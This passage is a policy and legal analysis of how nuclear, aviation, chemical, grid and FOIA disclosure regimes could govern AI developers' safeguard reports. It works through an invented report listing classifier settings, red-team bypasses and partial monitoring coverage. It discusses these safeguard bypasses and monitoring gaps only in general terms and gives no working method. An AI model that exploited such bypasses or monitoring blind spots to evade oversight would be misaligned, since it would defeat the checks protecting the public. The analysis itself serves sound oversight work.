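# Nuclear, aviation and other protected-disclosure rules as models for AI safeguard reports

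## AI safeguard reports and the rules for sharing sensitive documents

An AI safeguard report is a developer's account of how it prevents misuse of its AI model, how it tested those protections and why it judges them sufficient. Developers write these reports about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because those models can help malicious users too. The reports mostly cover misuse for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons.

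Governments want this information because they have to make rules for a technology they cannot easily inspect. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) calls this an evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. California responded with Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that lets frontier developers design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims.

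The details reviewers need to verify a safeguard report can also help attackers. Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops nearly every request for help with breaking into a computer network. To check this, a reviewer has to know how strict the filter is, which requests the testers tried and which ones got through. Someone planning a break-in would want the same information. If the developer removes it from the report, attackers can't use it, but everyone else has to take the developer's word that the filter works as claimed.

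Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, conclude that publication alone is not enough, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose that independent auditors read the sensitive material under secure conditions. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full audit report, and outsiders would receive a summarised or redacted one. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that assess AI models and might gain from such a system, but the point about confidential details does not depend on who carries out the audits.

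An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), would send details of training runs and model architecture only to government, to protect commercial secrets. Risk assessments, incident descriptions and a detailed explanation of safeguards and monitoring would also go to independent experts and to every developer that contributes information of its own. This wider group, which includes competitors, would therefore receive the material an attacker would most want. Kolt and colleagues do ask that government and expert recipients be able to keep the information secure, and they admit that the two categories of information overlap.

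What it takes to keep such information secure in many hands is a question that regulators of reactors, airports, chemical plants and power grids have worked on for decades. Each has built a protected-disclosure regime, meaning a set of rules that let sensitive information go to approved readers and forbid those readers to pass it on. (In employment law "protected disclosure" refers to whistleblowing, which is a different subject.)

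### An invented report with eight items

A single example makes it easier to test what these regimes would do with an AI document. Imagine a developer that has released a model which, without protections, could give real help to a person attacking computer networks. The developer, the model and all the figures are invented. Its safeguard report has eight items:

1. The threat model, which sets out who might try to misuse the model, with what skills and money. This one covers lone attackers and small criminal groups and leaves out hostile states.
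2. The list of protective layers. The developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added a classifier (a separate program that scores requests and answers for danger and blocks those that score too high), checks the identity of some customers and has staff review suspicious use.
3. The exact classifier settings, including the score at which the classifier blocks and the topics and languages it covers.
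4. Red-team effort and results. A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. Here 30 testers spent 2,000 hours and found two bypasses, a bypass being a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse.
5. An unfixed bypass, which still works on the released model.
6. A fixed bypass, with an account of the change that closed it.
7. Monitoring coverage and response time. The developer monitors all use of its own app but only a fifth of the traffic that reaches the model through business customers, and staff take six hours on average to suspend a suspicious account.
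8. The argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, in which the developer reasons from items 1 to 7 to its decision to release.

Some of these items are much more dangerous than others. An attacker would learn little from item 2 that they could not learn from an afternoon with the model, but item 5 would give them a working method. In item 4, the number of testers and hours can be shared with anyone, but the transcripts of successful attacks cannot. Item 8 is the part the public has the strongest interest in reading, but readers would find it hard to judge without knowing that one bypass remains open.

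Item 7 looks like an ordinary service statistic by itself. But an attacker can combine it with item 5 to identify the route into the model that is least likely to attract attention before the bypass has served its purpose. This is compilation risk, the danger that facts that are harmless alone become harmful together.

The sorting also changes over time. When the developer closes the open bypass, item 5 becomes the same kind of item as item 6, and a report that a reviewer approved a week earlier no longer describes the system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds.

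### Classified, controlled and public information

US officials classify information under an executive order when its disclosure would damage national security, and under the Atomic Energy Act when it would help someone design or make nuclear weapons. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, says on its *Information Security* page that a reader needs a clearance at or above the document's level and a need to know its contents. A private developer cannot classify its own safeguard report.

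Safeguards Information (SGI) is the nuclear regime's category of sensitive but unclassified information. It covers details of how licensees protect reactors, nuclear materials and fuel shipments. "Safeguards" here means physical security and the control of material, not AI classifiers. The NRC describes the handling of SGI as closer to that of Confidential documents than to that of other unclassified material. The NRC may also treat a physical-security weakness as classified if the plant has no compensating measure in place, depending on the potential consequences. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is item 5.

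Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is the US executive branch's umbrella category for protected unclassified information. Agencies previously used their own markings and procedures, which led to inconsistent handling and obstacles to sharing. President Obama ordered a common system in 2010, and the National Archives, which runs it, issued the governing rule in 2016. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), information must meet two conditions to qualify. The government, or someone acting on its behalf, must create or possess it, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or permit agencies to control it. An official's general sense that a document is sensitive is not enough. Under the same rule, marking a document as CUI when it does not qualify is misuse.

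A safeguard report must meet both tests to be CUI. A report that a developer writes for itself and keeps on its own systems is not CUI, however dangerous item 5 may be. If the developer sends a copy to a federal agency, the agency possesses it but must still find a law, regulation or policy that covers this kind of information.

Vetting establishes whether a person is trustworthy, while need to know is a separate judgement about whether that person requires the information in a particular document for a recognised task. A cleared reviewer (an outside expert whom the scheme has vetted and authorised to read the restricted version) might need items 1 and 8 to assess whether the developer has considered the right attackers, but not the classifier settings in item 3. CUI has a looser standard, under which an agency may generally share it for any "lawful Government purpose", meaning any activity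 that the government authorises or recognises as within its own legal powers or those of bodies such as local police forces.

Against all these controls stands the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It gives any person a right to federal agency records, and a requester can enforce that right in court. CSOSA's *FOIA*, a guide from a federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, counts nine exemptions and three special exclusions for law-enforcement records. Three of the exemptions bear on safeguard reports:

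- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. As TTB's *Nine Exemptions*, from the federal alcohol and tobacco regulator, gives the text, that statute must either leave the agency "no discretion on the issue" or set particular criteria or types of matter for withholding.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

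An agency also has to foresee that release would harm an interest which the exemption protects, as the Defense Health Agency's *FOIA Exemptions* explains.

FOIA applies to federal agencies, not private companies, so a safeguard report can be requested once a federal agency receives it. Neither the developer's "confidential" stamp nor a CUI marking exempts it. SGI has stronger protection because Congress passed a statute for it, 42 USC 2167, which brings it under Exemption 3.

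When only part of a record is exempt, the agency normally redacts the protected passages and releases the rest. *FOIA Exemptions*, from the federal truck-safety regulator FMCSA, states the condition that the protected portions "can be segregated from the unprotected portions of the record". This is simple for item 4 but much harder for item 8, where the sentence that makes the argument persuasive may also mention the open bypass.

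### Six regimes compared

Four of the regimes below apply to particular industries: SGI, Sensitive Security Information (SSI) in transport, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI), and Critical Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) for the power grid. A classified annex is a secret supplement to a public document. An embargo is an agreed period in which the people who know of a software flaw keep it private so that the maker can fix it. It usually rests on agreement and professional custom rather than statute.

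| Regime | What it protects | Who may read it | When protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGI | Details of physical security at nuclear sites and in shipments, including uncorrected weaknesses | People with a need to know who pass an FBI criminal-history check and a test of trustworthiness; some occupations are exempt from the checks | When the information no longer meets the criteria; for shipment schedules, 10 days after the last shipment in a series |
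| SSI | Transport-security information, such as airport and airline security programmes | "Covered persons" with a need to know, among them airport operators, airlines and certain ship owners | When the responsible agency decides in writing that the information no longer meets the criteria |
| CVI | Security plans and vulnerability assessments of high-risk chemical plants | Authorised users with a need to know | No fixed date |
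| CEII | Engineering, vulnerability and design details of critical grid equipment | Grid companies and officials who need it, and outsiders who show a need and sign a non-disclosure agreement | After five years, unless the government renews the designation |
| Classified annex | Information whose exposure would damage national security | People with a clearance at the right level and a need to know | On the date or event that the classifying agency sets, or when that agency declassifies it |
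| Vulnerability embargo | Details of a software flaw before users can install a fix | The finder, the maker and anyone they agree to tell | On the agreed date, or earlier if a fix comes out or the flaw leaks |

The rules differ most in the last column. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information*, a document must leave the SGI category once it no longer meets the criteria, but the decision must involve the NRC or the original decision-maker, and the provision sets no general deadline for review. For SSI, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) lets the Transportation Security Administration and the Coast Guard end protection in writing, also with no deadline. Embargoes and CEII protection have time limits. Neither approach suits item 5 by itself. A time limit could expire while the bypass still works, and without a required review, the description could remain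 restricted years after the developer withdrew the model.

On 2 September 2026, the National Archives office that oversees controlled unclassified information (CUI) told agencies to set a specific date or event for ending control of all CUI. It also told them to set up a process for communicating decisions when someone challenges a designation. Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* adds that contractors have often found it hard to work out what counts as CUI, and a new label could cause the same difficulty.

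The SGI rule offers some guidance for items 5 and 6. It protects the parts of inspection reports that reveal uncorrected weaknesses. Once the licensee has corrected a weakness, disclosure depends on an assessment that includes the effect on other licensees with similar security systems. Similarly, a bypass that one AI developer has closed may still work on a competitor's model, which would make item 6 more sensitive than its title suggests.

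Two of these regimes are unsettled. *Modernizing Security Requirements*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in June 2026, would loosen the rules for handling Safeguards Information (SGI) electronically. Licensees may now process SGI only on stand-alone computers unless the NRC approves another system. Under the proposal, they could view it on networked machines that meet the federal security standard for controlled unclassified information (CUI), and discuss it over commercially available encrypted lines without asking for approval first. The NRC reasons that it had come to expect nearly the same protection for this unclassified information as for classified material, and that the main threat comes from non-state attackers. The comment period closed on 27 July 2026.

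Congress let the authority for the chemical-plant security programme expire on 28 July 2023, according to *Chemical Facility Security*, a page by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. CISA ran the programme, and its *Evaluating Need to Know for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* states that the agency can no longer enforce compliance, inspect plants or require them to submit information. The programme's rules, including the part on CVI, were still on the books in August 2026. The design of CVI is still useful, but it also shows that a regime based on a temporary statute can outlast the programme it was meant to serve.

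### The order of the decisions

Whoever designs a scheme for the eight items has to start with the legal basis for withholding, because a contract, a trade-secret claim and a statute bind different people and offer different protection against a FOIA request. The next step is to define what the scheme protects, narrowly enough that item 2 is not withheld along with item 5. It makes sense to choose readers and decide how much vetting each group needs only after those two steps. Outside experts, rival developers and people who need a single restricted document pose different problems, and the nuclear, aviation, chemical and grid regimes have each dealt with some of them.

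Once the readers are chosen, the designer can work out which harmless items become sensitive when combined, which limits what the public summary (the version written for everyone) can contain. The designer then sets release dates, since some of what the summary omits will become safe to publish later. The checks on abuse come last and apply to all the earlier decisions. A developer that finds item 5 embarrassing but not dangerous has an incentive to call it dangerous, and outsiders who cannot read it cannot tell the difference.

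## Choosing a legal basis for withholding

The legal basis for a restricted report must let a government agency refuse Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests for it and must prohibit approved readers from passing it on. Many legal instruments do only one of these. A non-disclosure agreement binds the reviewer who signs it but gives an agency no grounds to refuse a FOIA request. Most FOIA exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require a company or reviewer who also has a copy to keep it confidential.

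### How a statute blocks release

Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects, is an agency's firmest ground for refusing a request. If the requester sues, the agency must show that the statute qualifies under the exemption and that the statute covers the record. The foreseeable-harm test does not apply, because Congress already decided the question of harm when it passed that statute.

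The statute must be federal, so a state law or an agency's own regulation is not enough. Since the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, a new statute must also cite Exemption 3 expressly. Without that citation, a law meant to keep AI reports secret could fail to protect them from a FOIA request.

Agencies often claim Exemption 3 together with Exemption 1, which covers classified information. The Justice Department's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) summarises a case in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence claimed both, relying on the National Security Act's protection of intelligence sources and methods. The court noted that the exemptions require different analyses, but in that case both depended on whether release would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. Intelligence agencies have a statute that covers the information they want to withhold,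 and Congress has passed comparable laws for reactors, transport and the power grid, but not for AI safeguards.

### What Milner took away

Until 2011, agencies could protect security data without a specific statute. Exemption 2 covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In *Crooker v. ATF* (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington read it to include internal material that would help someone evade the law. Agencies came to rely on this reading to withhold security plans and vulnerability assessments.

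Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington State, asked the Navy for data and maps showing how far the damage would reach if munitions stored there exploded. The Navy refused under Exemption 2, arguing that the maps could help an attacker. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against the Navy. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that the word "personnel" limits the exemption to matters such as hiring, pay and discipline. She accepted that the Navy might have good reason to keep the maps private, but said it could look to classification, the law-enforcement exemption or Congress instead.

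Later that year, Congress gave the Defense Department a statute, 10 USC 130e, that covers sensitive information about its critical infrastructure, including explosives safety data. To withhold it, the department must decide in writing that the public interest in release does not outweigh the reason for withholding.

Under *Milner*, a federal agency that holds the classifier settings (item 3) or the unfixed bypass (item 5) cannot refuse a request simply because the information would help an attacker. To withhold the information, the agency needs an exemption that covers it.

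### Five routes compared

| Route | Who must keep the information private | Penalty for disclosure | Who can challenge the secrecy | What the public may demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector statute | Whoever the statute names, often including private companies | Fines, and prison in some sectors | FOIA requesters, who can argue that a record falls outside the statute | Unprotected parts of records that agencies hold |
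| Statute for voluntary submissions | Mainly government; the company may still publish its own information | Under the 2002 act, a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal for federal employees; under the 2015 act, sanctions set by agencies | FOIA requesters | Records that agencies obtained by other means |
| Classification | Officials and cleared readers | Loss of clearance or job; up to 10 years in prison for some offences | Authorised holders, FOIA requesters and anyone who asks for a declassification review | A declassification review, and any unclassified parts |
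| Commercial confidentiality and contract | People who sign an agreement, and federal employees | Damages or an injunction for signatories; a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal for federal employees | Requesters, who can sue for release, and the developer, which can sue to prevent it | Information that the developer does not keep private, if an agency has it |
| State public-records exemption | That state's agencies | Varies, often none | Requesters, usually in state court | Whatever state law leaves open |

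Only a sector statute reliably does both jobs. The law on nuclear Safeguards Information binds private plant operators as well as officials. A similar law for AI could protect item 5 on the developer's servers and on a reviewer's laptop. Congress would have to pass it, and the lapse of the chemical-plant programme shows that Congress might also have to renew it.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 was meant to persuade companies to voluntarily tell the government about their weaknesses. A company sends the information to the Department of Homeland Security with a statement asking for protection. If the department accepts it as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, neither FOIA nor state public-records law can force its release, and litigants cannot use it directly in civil suits without the company's consent.

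The act would be a poor fit for a safeguard report. It covers information about the security of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and communications networks. A developer might argue that its model is now part of that infrastructure, but item 5 describes how to get harmful help from a model, which is not obviously the same as a weakness in a network. The act also protects only voluntary submissions, so a regulator that compelled safeguard reports would lose the protection.

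The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers defensive measures and cyber threat indicators, such as information that describes an attack method or a vulnerability. When a company shares these with the federal government under the act, agencies must withhold them under Exemption 3. The act also protects the company from lawsuits over the sharing, and governments may not use the information to take enforcement action against the company's lawful activities. This last restriction would fit poorly with a scheme for AI safeguard reports, because reviewers are supposed to act on what they read.

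Item 5 might count as an indicator if a court accepted that a model's refusals are a security control. But the act was written to address attacks on information systems, and someone who persuades a model to explain an intrusion technique has not necessarily attacked the developer's system. Items 1 and 8, the threat model and the argument about remaining risk, fit the definitions even less well.

The 2015 act was in force in late November 2026, but only until 11 December. It first expired on 30 September 2025 and was out of force for about six weeks. It has since lapsed a second time, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A stopgap funding bill provided the current extension (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). President Trump signed that bill on 2 September, according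 to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026).

The House has passed a defence bill that would keep the act in force through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 35 business associations ask for the provision to be kept in negotiations with the Senate. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If the act expires, a savings clause keeps protection in place for information that companies have already shared, but a developer would have no such assurance for a report sent afterwards.

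**Classification.** Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. A developer's own report normally fails that test, although a federal assessment of the same model could pass. Classification also excludes reviewers without a clearance, probably including most of the outside experts who could judge a safety classifier or a red-team result.

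**Commercial confidentiality.** Exemption 4 is the most likely basis for withholding a safeguard report that reaches a federal agency today. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose from a newspaper's request for store-by-store figures on food-stamp sales, the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government has promised to keep it private. Many courts had previously also required proof of substantial competitive harm.

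Items 3, 5 and 7 would probably meet the *Argus Leader* test. Item 2 would not if the developer describes the same protective layers on its website. The test depends on how the developer treats the information, not on how dangerous it is, so an embarrassing monitoring figure can qualify as easily as a working bypass.

The exemption also covers only information the government obtains from outside sources. If federal testers find a third bypass themselves, their account of it may not qualify, even though it is as dangerous as item 5. Exemption 4 by itself also does not restrict outside reviewers, so the developer has to bind them by contract. That contract cannot bind a journalist or rival who receives a leaked copy and has not signed it.

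**State exemptions.** Under California's Senate Bill 53, the state's public-records law does not apply to certain reports that developers must send to the state, including reports of critical safety incidents. That exemption covers California's copy, so a federal agency that obtains the same report needs a federal ground for withholding it.

### The lawsuit over the White House framework

Several of these routes are now in dispute in one case. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) told agencies to set up a classified benchmarking process within 60 days to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency's director decides which models cross that threshold.

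The other was a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to covered models up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and could help select those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from that release, although news reports often count them from the later public release. The order makes the government's access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

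Officials finished the framework by the start of August but did not publish it. An unnamed White House official told Axios on 3 August that information could be unclassified without officials having to "broadcast" it. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects what reporters learned from people briefed on the text. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that could threaten national security, but not open-source ones. During the government's review, a model would be kept in a high-security environment with logged access, and even the developer's employees would be restricted in using it.

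Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to four agencies on 7 August. It asked for the text, the participants and the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group sued all four agencies on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction to speed up their response.

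The White House science office produced 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything redacted apart from the names of two officials involved. The parties then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the cyber director's office sent a letter for all four agencies with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the contents:

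| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming the trusted partners cleared for early access, June to September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government withheld all 60 pages and said it could not separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claims in the documents it had reviewed by 6 November.

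**The government's grounds.** In its letter, the government claims under Exemption 1 that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Under Exemption 3, it relies on the 2015 information-sharing act. Under Exemption 4, it says the lists of trusted partners derive from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national-security purposes. Exemption 5 protects internal government deliberations and privileged communications, and the government invokes the privileges for presidential communications, deliberation and legal advice.

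The case for withholding is strongest for the partner lists. Customers' identities are ordinary commercial information that businesses keep private. A list of the organisations with early access to a powerful cyber model would also help anyone trying to steal that access.

Protect Democracy argues in its *Complaint* (2026) that agencies are running a secret regulatory system, in which Congress can't oversee terms it has not seen, companies outside the scheme can't tell why they were excluded, and courts can't review action they can't identify. The group doubts that the scheme is voluntary in practice, because in June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models. The group does not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, and it notes that the government has already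 shown the framework to selected AI companies.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, has also urged the White House to publish the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place. The public also has fewer other sources of information than before, because the federal centre that tests AI models has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found.

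The government's position is weakest on the framework's text. Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified benchmarking process but not for a classified framework, and in August an official described the framework as unclassified, though the official may have been speaking loosely. Officials can classify a record after someone has requested it, but Executive Order 13526 then requires them to decide document by document, with senior officials involved. A judge would probably want to know who classified this seven-page document and when.

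The Exemption 3 claim looks doubtful too. The 2015 act protects threat indicators and defensive measures that others share with the government, and neither a set of rules that the government wrote itself nor a customer list seems to fit that description. Exemption 5 applies to communications within and between agencies, so a final text that officials have shown to private companies is hard to describe as internal advice. The draft executive order seems to fit that exemption better, although the government says this draft is its only record of the legal authority for the programmes.

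Even a requester with good arguments may wait years. In the Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026), a researcher describes asking for a Justice Department analysis of a digital currency in November 2022. The department refused his request in 2025, and his lawsuit was dismissed in 2026. Claims of presidential privilege are also common. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026) reports that the department withheld a memo on a jet that Qatar had given the president, and that a White House official called the privilege claim "standard procedure".

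A scheme for safeguard reports could avoid most of this dispute by publishing rules on which models it covers, who may read the reports, how it chooses those readers and which law allows it to withhold information. Publishing these rules would not disclose item 3 or item 5, and it would let outsiders check whether a refusal follows the rules even when they can't see the document.

### Nuclear weapons and information that is secret from the start

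The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes some nuclear information, which it calls Restricted Data, secret from its creation. No official has to decide to classify it or stamp the page, so lawyers call it "born secret". Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. FOIA requesters cannot obtain it, because the act is an Exemption 3 statute.

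The government has claimed that this rule applies to private citizens who work from public sources. In 1979 it persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows such a rule.

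For an AI developer, the practical difficulty starts before there is a report to withhold. If a red team asks a model for help with a nuclear weapon and the model gives a correct, detailed answer that the government has never declassified, the transcript in item 4 could be Restricted Data, although nobody in government wrote it. Staff without clearances could not lawfully keep it or use it as a test case, and might not recognise what they had. The government also could not simply give them a list of correct answers to block.

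Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, worked around this in 2025 by building a classifier to separate dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones on subjects such as power stations, medicine or history. NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators, written at a level that Anthropic's staff could receive. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and tested it on artificial conversations, because it did not want to give the agency its users' real ones. It reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary tests.

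The arrangement let each side use the other's knowledge without holding its secrets, but it limits what outsiders can verify. If NNSA agreed, an outside reviewer could read the indicators and check how well the classifier follows them, but judging whether they cover the right dangers would take people with nuclear clearances. For cyber misuse, the subject of the invented report, no law makes a bypass secret from the moment it is discovered, so someone has to define in advance which details need protection.

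## Defining what is protected: nuclear Safeguards Information

Congress wrote a definition of this kind for the nuclear industry in 1980, when it added section 147 (42 USC 2167) to the Atomic Energy Act. The section requires the NRC to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of Safeguards Information (SGI). It also limits what the NRC may protect, and those limits are more useful than the prohibition for designing an AI scheme.

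### The wording of section 147

The section covers a company's procedures for controlling and accounting for special nuclear material, its security measures for nuclear materials in general, and the protection and location of equipment vital to a plant's safety. Information on these subjects qualifies only if it "specifically identifies" the "detailed" measures of a licensee or an applicant for a licence. A map of the alarms at one named reactor would qualify, but a statement that reactors have fences, alarms and armed guards would not.

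The NRC must also determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to have a significant adverse effect on public health and safety or on national defence and security. That effect must result from a significant increase in the likelihood of theft, diversion (moving nuclear material to an unauthorised use) or sabotage. A small increase in risk is not enough, and neither is embarrassment, lost business or public alarm.

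Even when information meets these conditions, the NRC must apply only "the minimum restrictions needed". If one paragraph of a long report describes a broken alarm, this duty favours protecting that paragraph and releasing the rest.

Congress barred the NRC from using the act to stop the public from learning the routes and quantities of shipments of spent fuel, nuclear waste and certain other materials. The NRC also can't use section 147 to withhold information from the authorised committees of Congress. The NRC's rules come close to the limit on routes, because they protect the schedule and itinerary of each specific shipment, and an itinerary is hard to distinguish from a route.

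The NRC must invite public comment before making an SGI regulation, although it can also issue an order. For each new regulation or order, it must tell Congress what type of information it intends to protect, why disclosure would cause the harm described in section 147, and why the restrictions are the minimum needed. Anyone who disputes an SGI decision can challenge it in court under FOIA.

Congress also used to receive a quarterly report on how the NRC applied every SGI regulation and order. That requirement ended on 15 May 2000 under a 1995 law that cancelled many recurring reports to Congress. Lawmakers still get the NRC's reasons for each new rule, but the section no longer entitles them to a regular account of how the NRC uses its powers under the section. An AI scheme would need that regular account because developers could misapply a sensible definition in individual safeguard reports.

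Under Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who violates a Safeguards Information (SGI) regulation can face a civil fine, "whether or not a licensee of the Commission". Violations of SGI regulations and orders are also subject to the Act's criminal penalties. The prohibition can therefore apply to a consultant or a former employee as well as the plant's owner.

### The NRC's list

The NRC's current rules, which date from 2008, turn the definition into a list, so plant staff do not have to judge the harm of every document afresh. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations includes:

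- the complete physical security plan for a site;
- drawings of the security system and layouts of the alarms, if members of the public could not easily discern them;
- guards' orders that give duress codes, patrol routes or schedules;
- lock combinations and passwords;
- the size, weapons and arrival times of the forces that would respond to an attack;
- the "adversary characteristics document", which relates to the attackers a plant must be able to defeat;
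- the parts of inspection reports that describe the security system in detail or reveal weaknesses the licensee has not corrected.

The NRC protects engineering and safety analyses only if they reveal details of a particular site and their disclosure would meet the harm test in section 147, so someone has to apply that test to each analysis.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, any person who "produces, receives, or acquires" SGI must protect it. The NRC can extend the rules to facilities they do not mention, but only for information within the scope of section 147.

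### Marking and handling

Every page of an SGI document must be marked at the top and bottom. The first page must also carry a warning about civil and criminal sanctions, the date on which the document was determined to contain SGI, and the name, title and organisation of the person who made that decision. An AI scheme could copy this rule with very little effort, and it would make a named person answerable for each restriction.

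The NRC requires marks on individual passages only in letters to and from the agency, not in the attachments, so a reader of a long security analysis may know that it contains SGI without knowing where. A safeguard report would need a mark on each passage because its eight items differ so much in sensitivity.

When no authorised person is present, staff must lock a document containing Safeguards Information in a security container that does not indicate its contents. They may copy the document without the originator's permission, but no more than they need. To post it, they put it in two sealed envelopes, with the marking on the inner one only. They must destroy it when they no longer need it. The NRC accepts shredded pieces up to a quarter of an inch wide if staff mix several pages together.

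The rule that SGI must normally stay on stand-alone computers would be hard to apply to the unfixed bypass (item 5), because a reviewer must send the bypass to the model to confirm that it works, and the model usually runs on the developer's networked servers.

The NRC has a lesser tier for some smaller sites, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information—Modified Handling* sets out. Readers must meet the same conditions in both tiers, and the lists of protected information largely overlap. The handling differs:

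| | SGI | SGI with modified handling |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sites | Power reactors, fuel plants and spent-fuel stores | Non-power reactors with less sensitive nuclear material |
| Storage when unattended | Locked security container | Locked file drawer or cabinet |
| Computers | Stand-alone machine | Machine assigned to the licensee's or contractor's site, with a password or encryption |
| End of protection for shipment schedules | 10 days after the last shipment in a series | 2 days after the shipment, or after departure if the shipment is already public knowledge |

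The tier depends on the site and its materials, not on the document. An alarm map for a small research reactor can go in a filing cabinet, while a similar map for a power station needs a security container. An AI scheme could similarly tie handling rules to the model's capability, so a bypass for a model that gives attackers little help would need less protection than the same bypass for a more capable model.

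### The looser category

The NRC also withholds information that is not SGI, under the label Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information (SUNSI). SUNSI covers personal details, legal advice, confidential sources, business secrets and much else. The NRC says its rules require it to protect details of a plant's physical security that are not SGI in the same way as commercial or financial information, which is exempt from public disclosure.

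Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information (SUNSI) is defined as information that is "generally not publicly available", and the information office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the policy for it. The NRC does not have to make the harm finding in section 147 before applying the label, or report to Congress on it. The label is also weaker than the Safeguards Information label, because the NRC can restrict information only where the Atomic Energy Act or another law gives it the power to do so. An outsider who obtains a SUNSI document has to protect it only if some other law or agreement applies.

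In November 2025, the NRC removed one provision from the rule on withholding confidential information. *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the agency said the provisions it rescinded that day were either inconsistent with statutes or duplicated other requirements.

### What the proposed rewrite would change

The security rules that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would loosen the requirements for handling SGI, but the NRC's explanation of these changes covers only computers and voice calls, not what counts as SGI. The NRC says the current requirement to use stand-alone computers, which aren't connected to a network, is a particular burden on companies that design new reactors with security built in. Under the proposal, licensees could view SGI on a networked computer if they used a system that keeps the files on a central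 server and sends only an image to the reader's screen. Draft guidance for calls would cover precautions such as turning off recording and automatic transcription.

The proposal would also let some reactors drop most of their physical-security measures. Their owners would have to show that the attackers the NRC plans for could not cause a large release of radiation, even without guards or operators to stop them. The owners would still have to follow the SGI rules where they apply.

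The NRC has called its rule on reusing data from government reactor projects its first major change to reactor regulations since the president ordered faster licensing, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. This suggests that the NRC had not yet finalized the security rewrite when it issued that rule.

### The eight items under the statutory test

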